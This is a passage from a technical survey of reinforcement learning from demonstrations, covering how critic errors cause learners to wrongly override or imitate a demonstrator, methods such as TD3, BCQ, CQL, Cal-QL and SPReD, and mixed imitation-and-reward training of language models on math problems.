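Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The filter has no smooth transition from imitation to reward, and the critic is too unreliable early in training to judge the clone's actions, so the learner loses guidance when it needs it most. The second explanation can't fully explain the results, because a learner whose filter discarded all guidance should do about as well as one that never had any, yet on Ant and HalfCheetah the filtered learner did much worse. Abrupt switching might account for the difference, as might the loss weights, since the filtered version had neither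 the strong imitation at the start nor the reduced weight on the untrained critic.

The experiment also used a different filter from the one on Nair and colleagues' stacking arm, which evaluated recorded actions in recorded states. Here the critic evaluated a clone's predicted actions, including those in states far from any recording. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this filter than against filtering in general.

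*Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) repeats the comparison and gives the same two explanations. Its figures match the earlier ones to two decimal places, so it appears to report the same experiment and should not count as a replication. It also gives the range of the demonstrations' scores. The learner with the falling imitation weight scored far above the best demonstration on HalfCheetah (4,354) but below the best one on Ant (5,487).

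### Release tied to performance

A schedule could avoid some errors of timing by responding to the learner's progress. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a demonstrator that was itself a trained program, called the teacher. The student acts, and the teacher supplies its own action probabilities for every state the student reaches. The loss is

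$$\ell_k=\ell_{RL}+\lambda_k\,H(\pi_T,\pi_S)$$

where $\ell_{RL}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss and $H$ is the cross-entropy between the teacher's policy and the student's, which is lowest when they agree.

Population-based training adjusts the weight $\lambda_k$. Many students train in parallel with different weights. Periodically, the algorithm compares each student's score with that of another student chosen at random. If the other student's score is significantly better, the algorithm replaces the first student's network and settings with copies of the other's. Small random changes then keep the settings varied. If students with less imitation score higher, low weights spread through the population.

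On 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world, a student with a large network reached its small teacher's final score after about 1 billion frames, while the teacher had needed 10 billion. The weight on the imitation loss was almost negligible after 2 billion frames, and the student's final score was 43% higher than the teacher's. Part of that lead came from the larger network, but the student also learned faster than an identical network without a teacher, reaching a score of 50 in about two-thirds the time.

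This test uses scores that the students earned, so a critic's overestimates can't trigger the release by themselves. However, it requires enough computing power to train a whole population. Each teacher also still has a single weight for all states, so the student can't keep imitating the teacher on one part of a task and stop on another. *REPAINT* (2020) uses the same kind of loss with a weight that simply starts large and shrinks to zero.

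LOGO (Learning Online with Guidance Offline), which Rengarajan and colleagues published in 2022, first improves the policy using reward in each update. A second step then moves the policy back towards the demonstrator's, within a limit on the KL divergence between the policies before and after that step. The limit shrinks when the learner's recent returns improve, so a learner that is stuck keeps its guidance for longer. However, if returns improve for some unrelated reason, the learner loses guidance it may still need.

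Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, which Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues introduced in the same year, phases out a guide policy instead of an imitation loss. The guide, often trained on demonstrations, controls the first $h$ steps of each episode and the learner controls the rest. Once the learner performs well enough from that point, $h$ gets smaller. If the guide handles the first 90 steps of a 100-step stacking task, the learner starts by practising placing the last block, and later takes over grasping and lifting it.

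This order suits long tasks with a single reward at the end, because a learner that masters the final steps first can then estimate the value of earlier steps accurately. But the learner can't override the guide in the opening steps while the guide still controls them. If a better route branches off in the first few steps, the learner may find it only when $h$ is nearly zero.

### Expert solutions in language-model training

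Since 2025, researchers have used similar combinations to train language models on math problems. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Behavior cloning here means supervised fine-tuning on solutions from an expert, usually a stronger model such as DeepSeek-R1. The reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The learner attempts each problem several times, and the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. The learner compares whole solutions and has no value estimate for each token.

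Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, introduced LUFFY, which puts one expert solution in a group with seven of the model's own. They kept only correct expert solutions and left out the division by the standard deviation. If $m$ of the model's seven attempts succeed, the expert solution's advantage is therefore

$$1-\frac{m+1}{8}=\frac{7-m}{8}$$

The expert solution's advantage is 0.875 when all seven of the model's attempts fail, 0.5 when three succeed, and zero when all seven succeed. Each successful attempt gets the same advantage as the expert solution, so with three successes the update reinforces four solutions equally. The guidance fades separately for each problem, so a hard problem keeps it after an easy one has lost it. Only final answers are compared, so a clumsy correct solution counts as much as an elegant one.

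LUFFY also weights individual tokens. Without this weighting, the update mostly reinforced expert tokens that the model already gave a high probability and had little effect on unlikely ones. The weighting makes the update about eight times as strong for a token with a probability of 1%, and a tenth as strong for one at 90%.

LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six math benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for reinforcement learning without expert solutions. Adding an ordinary imitation loss to reinforcement learning lowered the average to 40.1%.

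CHORD, from Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, tries all three ways of setting the weight. Its loss is

$$L=(1-\mu)\,L_{GRPO}+\mu\,L_{SFT}$$

In the first version, $\mu$ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 early in training and then stays there. In the second, $\mu=\max(0,\tau-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the model's average reward and $\tau$ is a threshold, so imitation stops once the average reward reaches the threshold. The third keeps $\mu$ at 0.1 and multiplies the loss on each expert token by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99.

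On a test of using software tools, reinforcement learning alone scored 77.1, the time schedule 77.6, and the token weighting 78.5. The reward rule scored 78.1 with a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7 it scored 75.6, worse than reinforcement learning alone, probably because the model had to keep imitating when it was already doing well. A rule based on success can therefore also reduce imitation at the wrong time.

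Training with the time schedule also made the model copy the expert's style. On math problems, the expert's solutions averaged 6,132 tokens and the original model's averaged 659. After training, the model's solutions averaged 6,081 tokens with the schedule and 2,444 with token weighting. Token weighting also gave slightly better results on two of three competition benchmarks.

Token weighting overrides the expert most strongly on tokens to which the model assigns a very low probability, because those tokens have almost no effect on training. But an unlikely token could be the step the model most needs to learn. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to unlikely tokens, and performance collapsed. LUFFY gives them more weight too, but its weight peaks at a probability of about 8% and falls to zero for the most improbable tokens.

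Later methods mostly change what controls the weight. Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), from *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), sets it from the model's success rate on each question. In practice, it imitates the expert when every attempt fails and uses reinforcement learning otherwise. *GAC* (2026) sets the overall weight from estimates of gradient noise and keeps CHORD's token weighting. *LAPO* (2026) tests the model on held-out problems after each step, once alone and once as part of a mixed policy, and raises the mixing weight if the mixture does better.

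| Method | What sets the weight on expert text | Where the weight applies |
|---|---|---|
| CHORD, time schedule | Training step | All expert text |
| CHORD, reward rule | Average reward | All expert text |
| CHORD, token weighting | Probability of the expert's token | Each token |
| LUFFY | Success of the model's attempts, and token probability | Each problem and each token |
| HPT | Success of the model's attempts | Each problem |
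| *GAC* | Gradient noise, and token probability | All expert text and each token |
| *LAPO* | Results on held-out problems | The whole mixture |

Other methods resemble Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning. Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and lets it write the rest. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also starts from partial solutions when training on hard problems.

*JudgeMix* (2026) is closer to a Q-filter, although it uses only supervised training. A judge checks the action the model would have taken at each step, and the imitation loss gets less weight where that action is valid. The model can then keep its own approach and still learn from its mistakes. Since the judge checks only validity, the model may keep an acceptable action where the expert's was better.

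### A corrected baseline

Much of the case for mixing rests on comparisons with the older approach of running imitation first and reinforcement learning second. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that software bugs had weakened the older approach in several influential papers. Training code is supposed to add up gradients from several small batches before each update, but a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, discarded all but the first batch when the optimizer ran on the CPU. A second bug averaged the loss incorrectly when solutions had different lengths. The bugs mainly affected the imitation stage of the baselines, while the mixed methods ran on other software without the DeepSpeed bug.

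With the bugs fixed, imitation followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0% on six math benchmarks, using the same 7-billion-parameter model as LUFFY. Imitation alone reached 52.2%, above LUFFY's published 50.1%. The best published score among the five mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues compared was 53.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with less math in its training, imitation followed by reinforcement learning scored 43.7% on five benchmarks, compared with 21.5% for the best mixed method. On questions outside math, one mixed method scored 62.5%, above the two-stage sequence's 59.9%, but the other four scored lower than the sequence.

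Limozin and colleagues argue that starting with imitation makes correct answers common, so reinforcement learning gets plenty of reward from its first step. The Llama model began that stage with a training reward of about 60%, which two mixed methods never came near. Reinforcement learning then shortened the first model's solutions from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700, so the model departed from the expert's long-winded style without a gradually fading imitation loss.

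Switching abruptly from imitation to reinforcement learning worked badly for Nair and colleagues' stacking arm because an untrained critic ruined the cloned actor. GRPO has no critic to train, which may be why an abrupt switch is safer for language models.

Limozin and colleagues did not test CHORD, but its supervised baselines ran on LLaMA-Factory, one of the affected frameworks, so its lead over the sequence is uncertain. Its lead over reinforcement learning alone does not depend on those baselines. None of the mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues evaluated started from a properly trained clone, so mixing might still help after a good imitation stage.

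## How critic errors cause wrongful overrides

A learner that relies on its critic will wrongly override the demonstrator whenever the critic rates the learner's action too high relative to the demonstrated one. A fading imitation loss only postpones the problem, because the learner relies on its value estimates once the loss is gone. An error that raises both ratings equally does no harm, since the decision depends on the difference between them. But several kinds of error tend to favor the learner's action.

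### Choosing among noisy estimates

Suppose the demonstrated action is really worth 1.0 and a rival is worth 0.8. The critic's estimate of each is off by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the two errors are independent. The difference between the estimates then averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt2\approx0.42$. The rival comes out ahead with probability

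$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{0.2}{0.42}\right)\approx 32\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Now give the learner nine such rivals and let it compare the demonstrated action with the one that the critic rates highest. If $z$ is the error on the demonstrated action, in standard deviations, each rival stays below that action with probability $\Phi(z+0.67)$. Averaging over $z$, with $\varphi$ as its density, gives the chance of a wrongful override:

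$$1-\int\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z+0.67)^9\,dz\approx 76\%$$

The critic is as accurate as before, but it now has nine chances to overestimate an alternative to the demonstrator's action. The highest-rated alternative is rated about 1.25 on average, which is more than the true value of any action in the state.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, the paper that introduced TD3, credit this point to Thrun and Schwartz, who made it in 1993. Errors $\epsilon_a$ that average zero for every single action still bias the maximum upwards:

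$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\big(Q(s,a)+\epsilon_a\big)\Big]\ \ge\ \max_a Q(s,a)$$

Q-learning also uses the inflated maximum in the bootstrapped target for the previous step. With a discount factor of 0.98 and no immediate reward, that target averages at least 1.22 in this example, when it should be 0.98.

In double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010 and DQfD uses in a modified form, the learner chooses an action with one estimate and evaluates it with a second. If the two are independent, the second estimate of the chosen rival averages 0.8, so the target is no longer inflated. But the learner still chooses a rival 76% of the time when it uses the first estimate. The method corrects the value that the learner passes back to earlier states but doesn't improve this choice.

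Training the actor makes wrongful overrides more likely because each update moves its action in the direction that raises the critic's rating. That rating is the true value plus an error, so training increases both, and the actor tends to settle on an action whose error is large and positive. The demonstrator chose the recorded action without consulting the critic, so that action's error is as likely to be negative as positive. A Q-filter therefore compares an action selected for its high rating with one that wasn't, which biases the comparison against the demonstrator. Continuous commands offer far more than nine alternatives, although neighboring commands have similar errors and so don't count as separate chances of a large positive error.

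The TD3 paper proves a version of this for small updates. Start from one policy and update it in two ways. The first update follows the gradient of the critic's estimate $\hat Q$ and gives a policy $\pi_c$. The second follows the gradient of the true values $Q$ and gives $\pi_t$. Averaged over states,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat Q(s,\pi_c(s))\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\,\hat Q(s,\pi_t(s))\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\,Q(s,\pi_t(s))\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\,Q(s,\pi_c(s))$$

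The first inequality holds because $\pi_c$ took the best step according to the critic, and the last because $\pi_t$ took the best step according to the true values. The middle one assumes that the critic does not underestimate the value of $\pi_t$ on average. Together, the three inequalities imply that the critic overestimates the value of the actor it trained.

To see whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues ran DDPG, the algorithm used for the stacking arm, on two simulated walking robots. They compared the critic's average rating over 10,000 states with the returns the policy earned over 1,000 episodes. The ratings were clearly too high. They also describe a feedback loop in which a poor critic rates a poor action highly, and the next update makes the actor more likely to choose it.

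### Rating actions that nobody demonstrated

More data reduces random noise, but only for actions that the data contains. Other actions remain subject to extrapolation error, the problem behind DQfD's ungrounded values. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave it this name and identified three causes:

- The data may contain nothing close to the action.
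- In an environment with an element of chance, a few recorded outcomes may not be typical.
- Training reduces the critic's error mostly on the states and actions that are common in the data, which may not be those that the current policy prefers.

The critic's extrapolated ratings can be too low or too high. The actor moves towards actions with high ratings, so the errors that affect its behavior are mostly overestimates.

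Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on fixed data for a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop forwards. One dataset came from a learner that explored widely, one from another DDPG learner training at the same time, and one from a trained expert. In all three cases, the new learner did much worse than the program that had supplied its data. The expert dataset, the most relevant here, held a million steps of good behavior and hardly any bad examples to copy, yet the learner soon overrode the expert's choices with actions the expert would not have taken. Its value estimates diverged and it never learned to hop well.

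*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar result on Atari. In its experiments, existing offline learners trained on data from a single policy scored below that policy, and the algorithms with stable value estimates performed best.

Bootstrapping carries these errors back to earlier states. Let $e_i$ be the amount by which the critic's estimate at step $i$ overshoots its own target. Substituting each target into the one before, as the TD3 paper does, gives

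$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,(r_i+e_i)\right]$$

so the critic treats its future errors as if they were rewards. An overshoot of only 0.01 at every step adds up to almost 0.5 over a long episode with a discount factor of 0.98. In the block-lifting example, a difference of 0.04 was enough to override the operator.

The operator's high lift leads to states that the recordings cover, while the low path may lead to states that they don't. The accumulated errors would cancel if both actions led to the same later states, but here the value estimate for the learner's action can accumulate larger errors, and some of them will be in that action's favor.

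### A critic out of step with its actor

In the stacking task of Nair and colleagues, an untrained critic could ruin a cloned actor within one epoch. Such a critic still assigns a value to every action, and those values increase in some direction. With no cloning loss to counter it, training moved the actor in that direction and away from the demonstrated actions, even though the values were not based on any evidence.

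Nair and colleagues tried to fix this by first training the critic on replay data, but that also failed. They attributed the failure to the lack of data from the actor's current behavior. Extrapolation error would explain why. A clone's lifts differ slightly from the operator's, and a critic trained only on other lifts has to extrapolate to estimate how much those differences lower the return.

Nair and colleagues also report that resets to the middle of a demonstration inflated the Q-values unrealistically. In a table with a separate entry for each state and action, changing where episodes start would not change the correct values. The inflation presumably arises because the network is trained on many nearly finished towers and generalizes their high values to earlier states. Nair and colleagues did not measure whether the inflation changed which actions the critic ranked highest, so the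 result does not show that it would cause wrongful overrides.

### Whether practice corrects the error

A learner that acts in the environment can correct overestimates by trying the overrated actions, as IBRL's robot does. The BCQ paper (*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*) suggests that extrapolation error can help such a learner by leading it to explore actions it knows little about. An offline learner can't test its value estimates, so its overestimates remain uncorrected.

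In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) used a "tandem" experiment to isolate the effect of acting. It was based on a 1963 study in which Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movements. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision. In the tandem experiment, two learners with the same design learned Atari games. Only the active learner played, but both trained on its experience, using identical batches in the same order.

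The passive learner generally failed to play well, even though the active learner succeeded with the same data. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average over 57 games. Their value estimates usually agreed for the actions that the active learner took and agreed less for the others. In about 12 games, the passive learner strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

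A second version of the experiment is closer to learning from a demonstrator. Ostrovski and colleagues trained a learner, copied it, and froze the original so that it only generated data. The copy started with the same network weights, so it agreed completely with its demonstrator, and it then trained on a steady supply of the demonstrator's play. In all but the easiest games, this training led the copy to override a good demonstrator, and its performance rapidly collapsed.

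Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the root cause is a network estimating the values of actions that the data rarely contains, and that bootstrapping amplifies the problem. When the passive learner received the active learner's targets instead of computing its own, it stopped overestimating relative to the active learner, but its scores improved only a little. The collapse also occurred without bootstrapping, when the copy learned to predict the returns that its demonstrator had earned. More random moves by the active learner helped the passive one because the data then covered more alternatives, whereas extra training updates on the same data made the passive learner worse.

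When 10% to 20% of the passive learner's data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. The stacking arm drew about 89% of each batch from its main replay buffer, so it should have had enough of its own experience to avoid this kind of collapse. But robot control differs from Atari in many ways, so these percentages may not apply to it.

Correction by practice also takes time. The highest-rated of the nine rivals has a rating of 1.25 and a true value of 0.8. If each trial moves the rating a tenth of the way towards the true value, it falls below the demonstrated action's 1.0 on the eighth trial. On average, about two of the nine rivals start with ratings above 1.0, so a second one may then take the first one's place. These trials do little harm in a video game, but on a real robot each could knock over a tower. A single trial could also break the gripper,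 which is why Hu and colleagues limited their robot's movements regardless of the critic's ratings.

Practice corrects the critic in the states the learner reaches, but a Q-filter compares actions in recorded states. If the learner's new route no longer passes near a recorded state, only the network's generalization from other states can correct the critic's ratings there.

Practice corrects underestimates, the problem that led Hu and colleagues to use soft selection, less reliably than overestimates. This difference matters because most remedies for overestimation lower ratings.

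### Lower ratings and their price

TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower rating in the target for both:

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{j=1,2}Q_j\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

Fujimoto and colleagues chose to take the minimum of the two critics' ratings after finding that double Q-learning reduced overestimation in actor-critic learners but did not remove it. The two critics are not independent, because they learn from the same replay buffer and from each other's targets, and in some states the second critic's rating is even higher than the first's. Taking the minimum can make the ratings too low, but they preferred this to overestimation because the actor avoids underrated actions and so does not spread the error through its updates. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that several experiments have since confirmed the underestimation.

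Some methods, such as IBRL, also use the lower rating to choose between actions. The next table shows how this affects the choice in an idealized case with two independent critics and a demonstrated action worth 1.0. In the first two rows, every rating has a standard deviation of 0.3. In the last two, the standard deviation is 0.1 for the demonstrated action and 0.5 for an unfamiliar rival.

| Rival | Chance of an override, one critic | Chance of an override, lower of two | Kind of override |
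|---|---|---|---|
| One familiar action worth 0.8 | 32% | 28% | Wrongful |
| The best-rated of nine familiar actions worth 0.8 | 76% | 71% | Wrongful |
| One unfamiliar action worth 0.8 | 35% | 15% | Wrongful |
| One unfamiliar action worth 1.2 | 65% | 48% | Justified |

When the critics' estimates are equally accurate for both actions, taking the minimum lowers both ratings by the same amount on average and changes the decision very little. Averaging the two critics would do slightly better, with a 25% chance of a wrongful override in the first row. The minimum has a much larger effect on an unfamiliar action, because the two critics are likely to disagree about it, and the lower rating then falls well below the true value. This prevents many wrongful overrides, but it also makes the learner reject a better action about half the time. Methods with more than two critics use the disagreement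 among the critics as an explicit measure of uncertainty.

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) to address extrapolation error by restricting the choice of actions. A second network learns to generate actions like those in the data. BCQ draws several of these, adjusts each within a small range and takes the one with the highest estimated value. It is close to behavior cloning with one draw and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning when the draws and adjustments are unlimited.

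In the BCQ paper's experiments, BCQ matched or beat the policy that produced the data on every task, although plain cloning did best on the expert recordings. Some recordings came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ did far better than this noisy demonstrator, so it could still reject bad recorded actions. But it can't go far beyond the data. If operators lifted the block to between 0.7 and 0.8 and the adjustment range is 0.05, BCQ can hardly go below 0.65, even if 0.50 is safe and quicker.

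Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves every action available but makes unfamiliar ones look worse. A common form adds this term to the critic's loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

Minimizing the term lowers the ratings of the policy's own actions and raises those of the recorded actions in $D$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of both effects.

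Too large a penalty causes wrongful imitation. Suppose the low path over the tower is really worth 0.74 and the operator's high lift 0.70. If the penalty takes 0.10 off the low path, its rating falls to 0.64, and a Q-filter keeps applying the cloning loss to the slower high lift. That loss keeps the actor away from the low path, so the learner gathers little evidence that could raise the rating again.

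Pessimism can also cause wrongful overrides once an offline learner starts to practise. Suppose bootstrapping has spread the low values until the high lift, worth 0.70, is rated only 0.20. The learner tries a clumsy sideways path worth 0.40, soon rates it correctly, and switches to it because its rating is now twice the lift's. Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), which Nakamoto and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this by preventing the penalty from pushing values below those of a reference policy, such as the one that produced the data. If this kept the lift's rating at 0.60 or above, the learner would not switch to the clumsy path.

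*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) offers some support for calibration. In the study, offline learning was one stage of a longer online process and was followed by further practice. Further practice with implicit Q-learning lowered performance in almost every case, contrary to earlier studies, while practice with Cal-QL raised it in more cases. Implicit Q-learning keeps unrecorded actions out of the critic's targets, but this was not enough to ensure that performance improved during practice.

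Layer normalization limits extrapolation without a penalty on unfamiliar actions. RLPD, one of the methods that Hu and colleagues compared with IBRL, uses it in the critic. For every input, the layer rescales the outputs of the hidden units to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the last hidden layer has $d$ units, the vector of their outputs then has a length of $\sqrt d$, however strange the action. The rating is a weighted sum of these outputs, so with weights $w$, and leaving aside the layer's own adjustable scale and offset,

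$$|Q(s,a)|\le\lVert w\rVert\sqrt d$$

An untried action therefore can't get an arbitrarily high rating merely by being far from the data, which makes runaway values less likely. But the bound doesn't ensure that the ratings are in the right order, so an untried action can still be rated slightly above a better demonstrated one.

### Carrying a critic from recordings into practice

Many learners now train on recordings and then practise. The standard method keeps both the actor and the critic from the first stage, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 question whether the critic is worth keeping.

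Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, compared a pretrained critic with a randomly initialized one on six simulated robot-arm tasks, starting both from the same cloned policy. Pretraining the critic gave little or no benefit, and on several tasks it made later learning worse. Where it sped up early learning, the advantage disappeared with further training.

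One explanation for the critic's errors is that a critic trained on the cloned policy's behavior estimates that policy's Q-values, while the learner eventually needs those of a better policy. A test of this explanation used a base policy that succeeded almost every time. Its critic's preferences between actions were close to, but not the same as, those of a critic from a fully trained reinforcement learner.

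The second part resembles the problem Gao and colleagues described in 2018. A single policy produces a narrow range of actions in each state, so the critic learns how good the state is but learns little about which actions are better. Such a critic can predict returns accurately and still be useless for deciding when to override. Training the critic offline to look for higher-valued actions did not help either. Dong and colleagues instead trained several policies on the same data and let each act, which gave the critic more varied actions to compare. This improved performance by an average of 26% over ordinary critic pretraining.

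Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* and train no critic in the first stage. They train the policy to imitate the recordings, then train a new critic on them during a warm-up that lasts only 0.5% of the total training steps. On five groups of simulated manipulation tasks, this matched or improved on the standard recipe with each of four algorithms. One algorithm gained most on a puzzle task, where its success rate rose from below 40% to about 70%. On three other robot-arm tasks, the two recipes mostly performed about the same.

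They attribute the gains to pessimism in the inherited critic. The recordings contain many failures and mediocre attempts, and bootstrapping spreads their low returns back to earlier steps. On one block-stacking task, the inherited critic's ratings stayed low during practice while the fresh critic's rose quickly. This is suggestive, but the learner with the fresh critic also succeeded more often, so its true values were higher too. In a 16-state grid world, where they could calculate exact values, the fresh critic was more accurate throughout practice, but they had built the mismatch between the recordings and the true values into that example.

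A short warm-up on recordings worked here, although a similar idea had failed on Nair and colleagues' stacking arm. One likely reason is that three of the four algorithms keep a loss that pulls the actor towards the cloned policy. The stacking actor that was ruined had no such loss. The datasets were also much larger than 100 demonstrations, with up to 100 million steps for one group of tasks, so the critic had more alternatives to learn from.

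*Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stage in which a new critic trains on the recordings and a small amount of fresh experience. The learner then follows a weighted mixture of the old and new critics, with the weights changing on a schedule.

Another way to warm up is to let the pretrained policy act for a while before any updates, so that the critic's first new data reflects what the policy actually does. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 63 combinations of dataset, task and pretraining method, with ten runs of each. The pretrained policy clearly outperformed the recordings in 32 of these settings, and in 27 of those, a warm-up of 5,000 steps beat continued pessimism. Pessimism won in the other five, where the policy was already close to optimal and had little to gain from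 departing from familiar actions. Elsewhere, pessimism also reduced early losses of performance but limited later improvement, as one would expect if it was causing wrongful imitation.

In 23 other settings, the recordings were clearly better than the pretrained policy, as with near-expert demonstrations of a task with sparse rewards. Methods that kept training on the recordings performed best in 19 of these. When training continued without the recordings in a representative run, the critic's squared error on them exceeded 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps, and its ratings of the recorded actions diverged. Discarding good demonstrations after pretraining can therefore make the critic's ratings of them very inaccurate, even while the learner gains experience of its own.

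Li and colleagues also used the critic to judge whether the policy or the recordings were better, and predicted from this which kind of method would do best in each setting. These predictions were right in 51% of settings and pointed to the wrong kind of method in 30%. Predictions based on the actual returns of the policy and the recordings were right in 71% and pointed to the wrong kind in 5%. Returns can't establish the value of a single demonstrated action, but they gave a much better indication than the critic of whether the learner had surpassed its demonstrator overall.

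## Using uncertainty to decide when to depart from the demonstrator

A single rating for each action doesn't show how wrong it might be, so several methods also estimate the uncertainty of the ratings and use it to decide how strongly to imitate the demonstrator. These methods can make very different decisions from the same estimates.

Suppose the critic rates a demonstrated action at 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learner's own action at 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A Q-filter ignores the standard deviations and drops the demonstration. Of two rules from Zhu and colleagues, SPReD-P keeps the cloning loss at about a third of its strength, and SPReD-E gives the loss no weight. A stricter rule might allow an override only if the learner's range lies entirely above the demonstrated action's range. With ranges of one standard deviation either way, the learner's action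 spans 0.40 to 0.80 and the demonstrated action spans 0.40 to 0.60. These overlap, so this rule keeps the cloning loss at full strength.

### SPReD's two weights

SPReD (Smooth Policy Regularisation from Demonstrations) trains ten critics with the same design but different random starting weights. At each update, all ten learn from the same batch and target, which uses the lower rating from a randomly chosen pair of critics. The actor follows the average of the ten. For every recorded state, Zhu and colleagues have ten ratings of the demonstrated action and ten of the actor's, with means $\hat Q_d$ and $\hat Q_\pi$ and standard deviations $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_\pi$.

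SPReD-P treats both sets as normally distributed and weights the cloning loss by the probability that the demonstrated action is better:

$$p_P=\Phi\left(\frac{\hat Q_d-\hat Q_\pi}{\sqrt{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_\pi^2}}\right)$$

In the example this is $\Phi(-0.1/\sqrt{0.05})$, or about 0.33.

The formula assumes that the two ratings vary independently, but the same ten critics produce both. A critic that overrates the state will probably overrate both actions. If the correlation were 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference would be 0.12 instead of 0.22, and the probability would fall to 0.20. Ignoring a positive correlation therefore makes the comparison look less certain than it is.

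A weight of 0.33 on the cloning loss can still leave the actor close to the demonstrated action, rather than a third of the way there from the learner's preferred one. In the block-lifting example, the demonstrated height is 0.80 and the learner prefers 0.50. If the full cloning loss has ten times the weight of the learner's preference, the actor settles at 0.77 with the full loss and at 0.73 with a third of it.

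SPReD-E uses the size of the demonstrated action's lead, $A=\hat Q_d-\hat Q_\pi$:

$$p_E=\mathrm{clip}\big(e^{A/\beta}-1,\;0,\;1\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is ten times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the ratings), averaged over the two sets. The weight is zero whenever the demonstrated action has the lower average, so SPReD-E never imitates an action that a Q-filter using the same averages would reject. It imitates fully only when the demonstrated action's average is higher by a very large margin, about nine standard deviations for normally distributed ratings with equal spread.

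The next table applies the rules to other ratings. The number after each "±" is one standard deviation. The last column shows the rule that requires separate ranges.

| Demonstrated action | Learner's action | Q-filter | SPReD-P | SPReD-E | Separate ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 ± 0.1 | 0.60 ± 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.50 ± 0.01 | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 ± 0.1 | 0.50 ± 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 1 |
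| 0.60 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.50 ± 10 | 0.60 ± 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

Zhu and colleagues define $\beta$ differently in their theory, where it depends on the interquartile range of all the pooled ratings. That range can't shrink below the gap between the two actions. As the critics come to agree, the theoretical weight on a better demonstrated action therefore approaches only $e^{0.1}-1$, or about 0.11. The weight in their implementation rises to 1, so the proof for the high-certainty case does not apply to the algorithm they ran.

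### What the variance lemma proves

Zhu and colleagues prove a lemma that a graded weight gives steadier gradients than a Q-filter's on-off switching. Let $g$ be the cloning gradient for one demonstrated step. A filter contributes either $g$ or nothing, while SPReD-P always contributes $p_P\,g$. If the filter keeps the step with probability $p_P$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{filtered})=\mathrm{Var}(p_P\,g)+\mathbb{E}\big[g^2\,p_P(1-p_P)\big]$$

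The last term is never negative, so the filter's variance is at least as high. With $g=1$ and $p_P=0.33$, it adds about 0.22.

The lemma assumes that gradients are bounded and that training samples the demonstrations independently. Its proof also treats the filter, given the ensemble's ratings, as a coin toss with probability $p_P$, whereas an actual Q-filter makes a fixed decision from those ratings. If the critics' ratings favor every demonstrated action in a batch, with probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, the filter's weight is always 1 while SPReD-P's weight varies. The coin toss is a better model of a filter with a single critic, if that critic is like a random draw from the ensemble.

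Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover SPReD-E either, but they measured lower gradient variance for both variants than for binary filtering on a block-pushing task. Lower variance doesn't make the comparison more accurate. Under the lemma's assumptions, SPReD-P and the filter pull the learner towards the demonstrator equally strongly on average.

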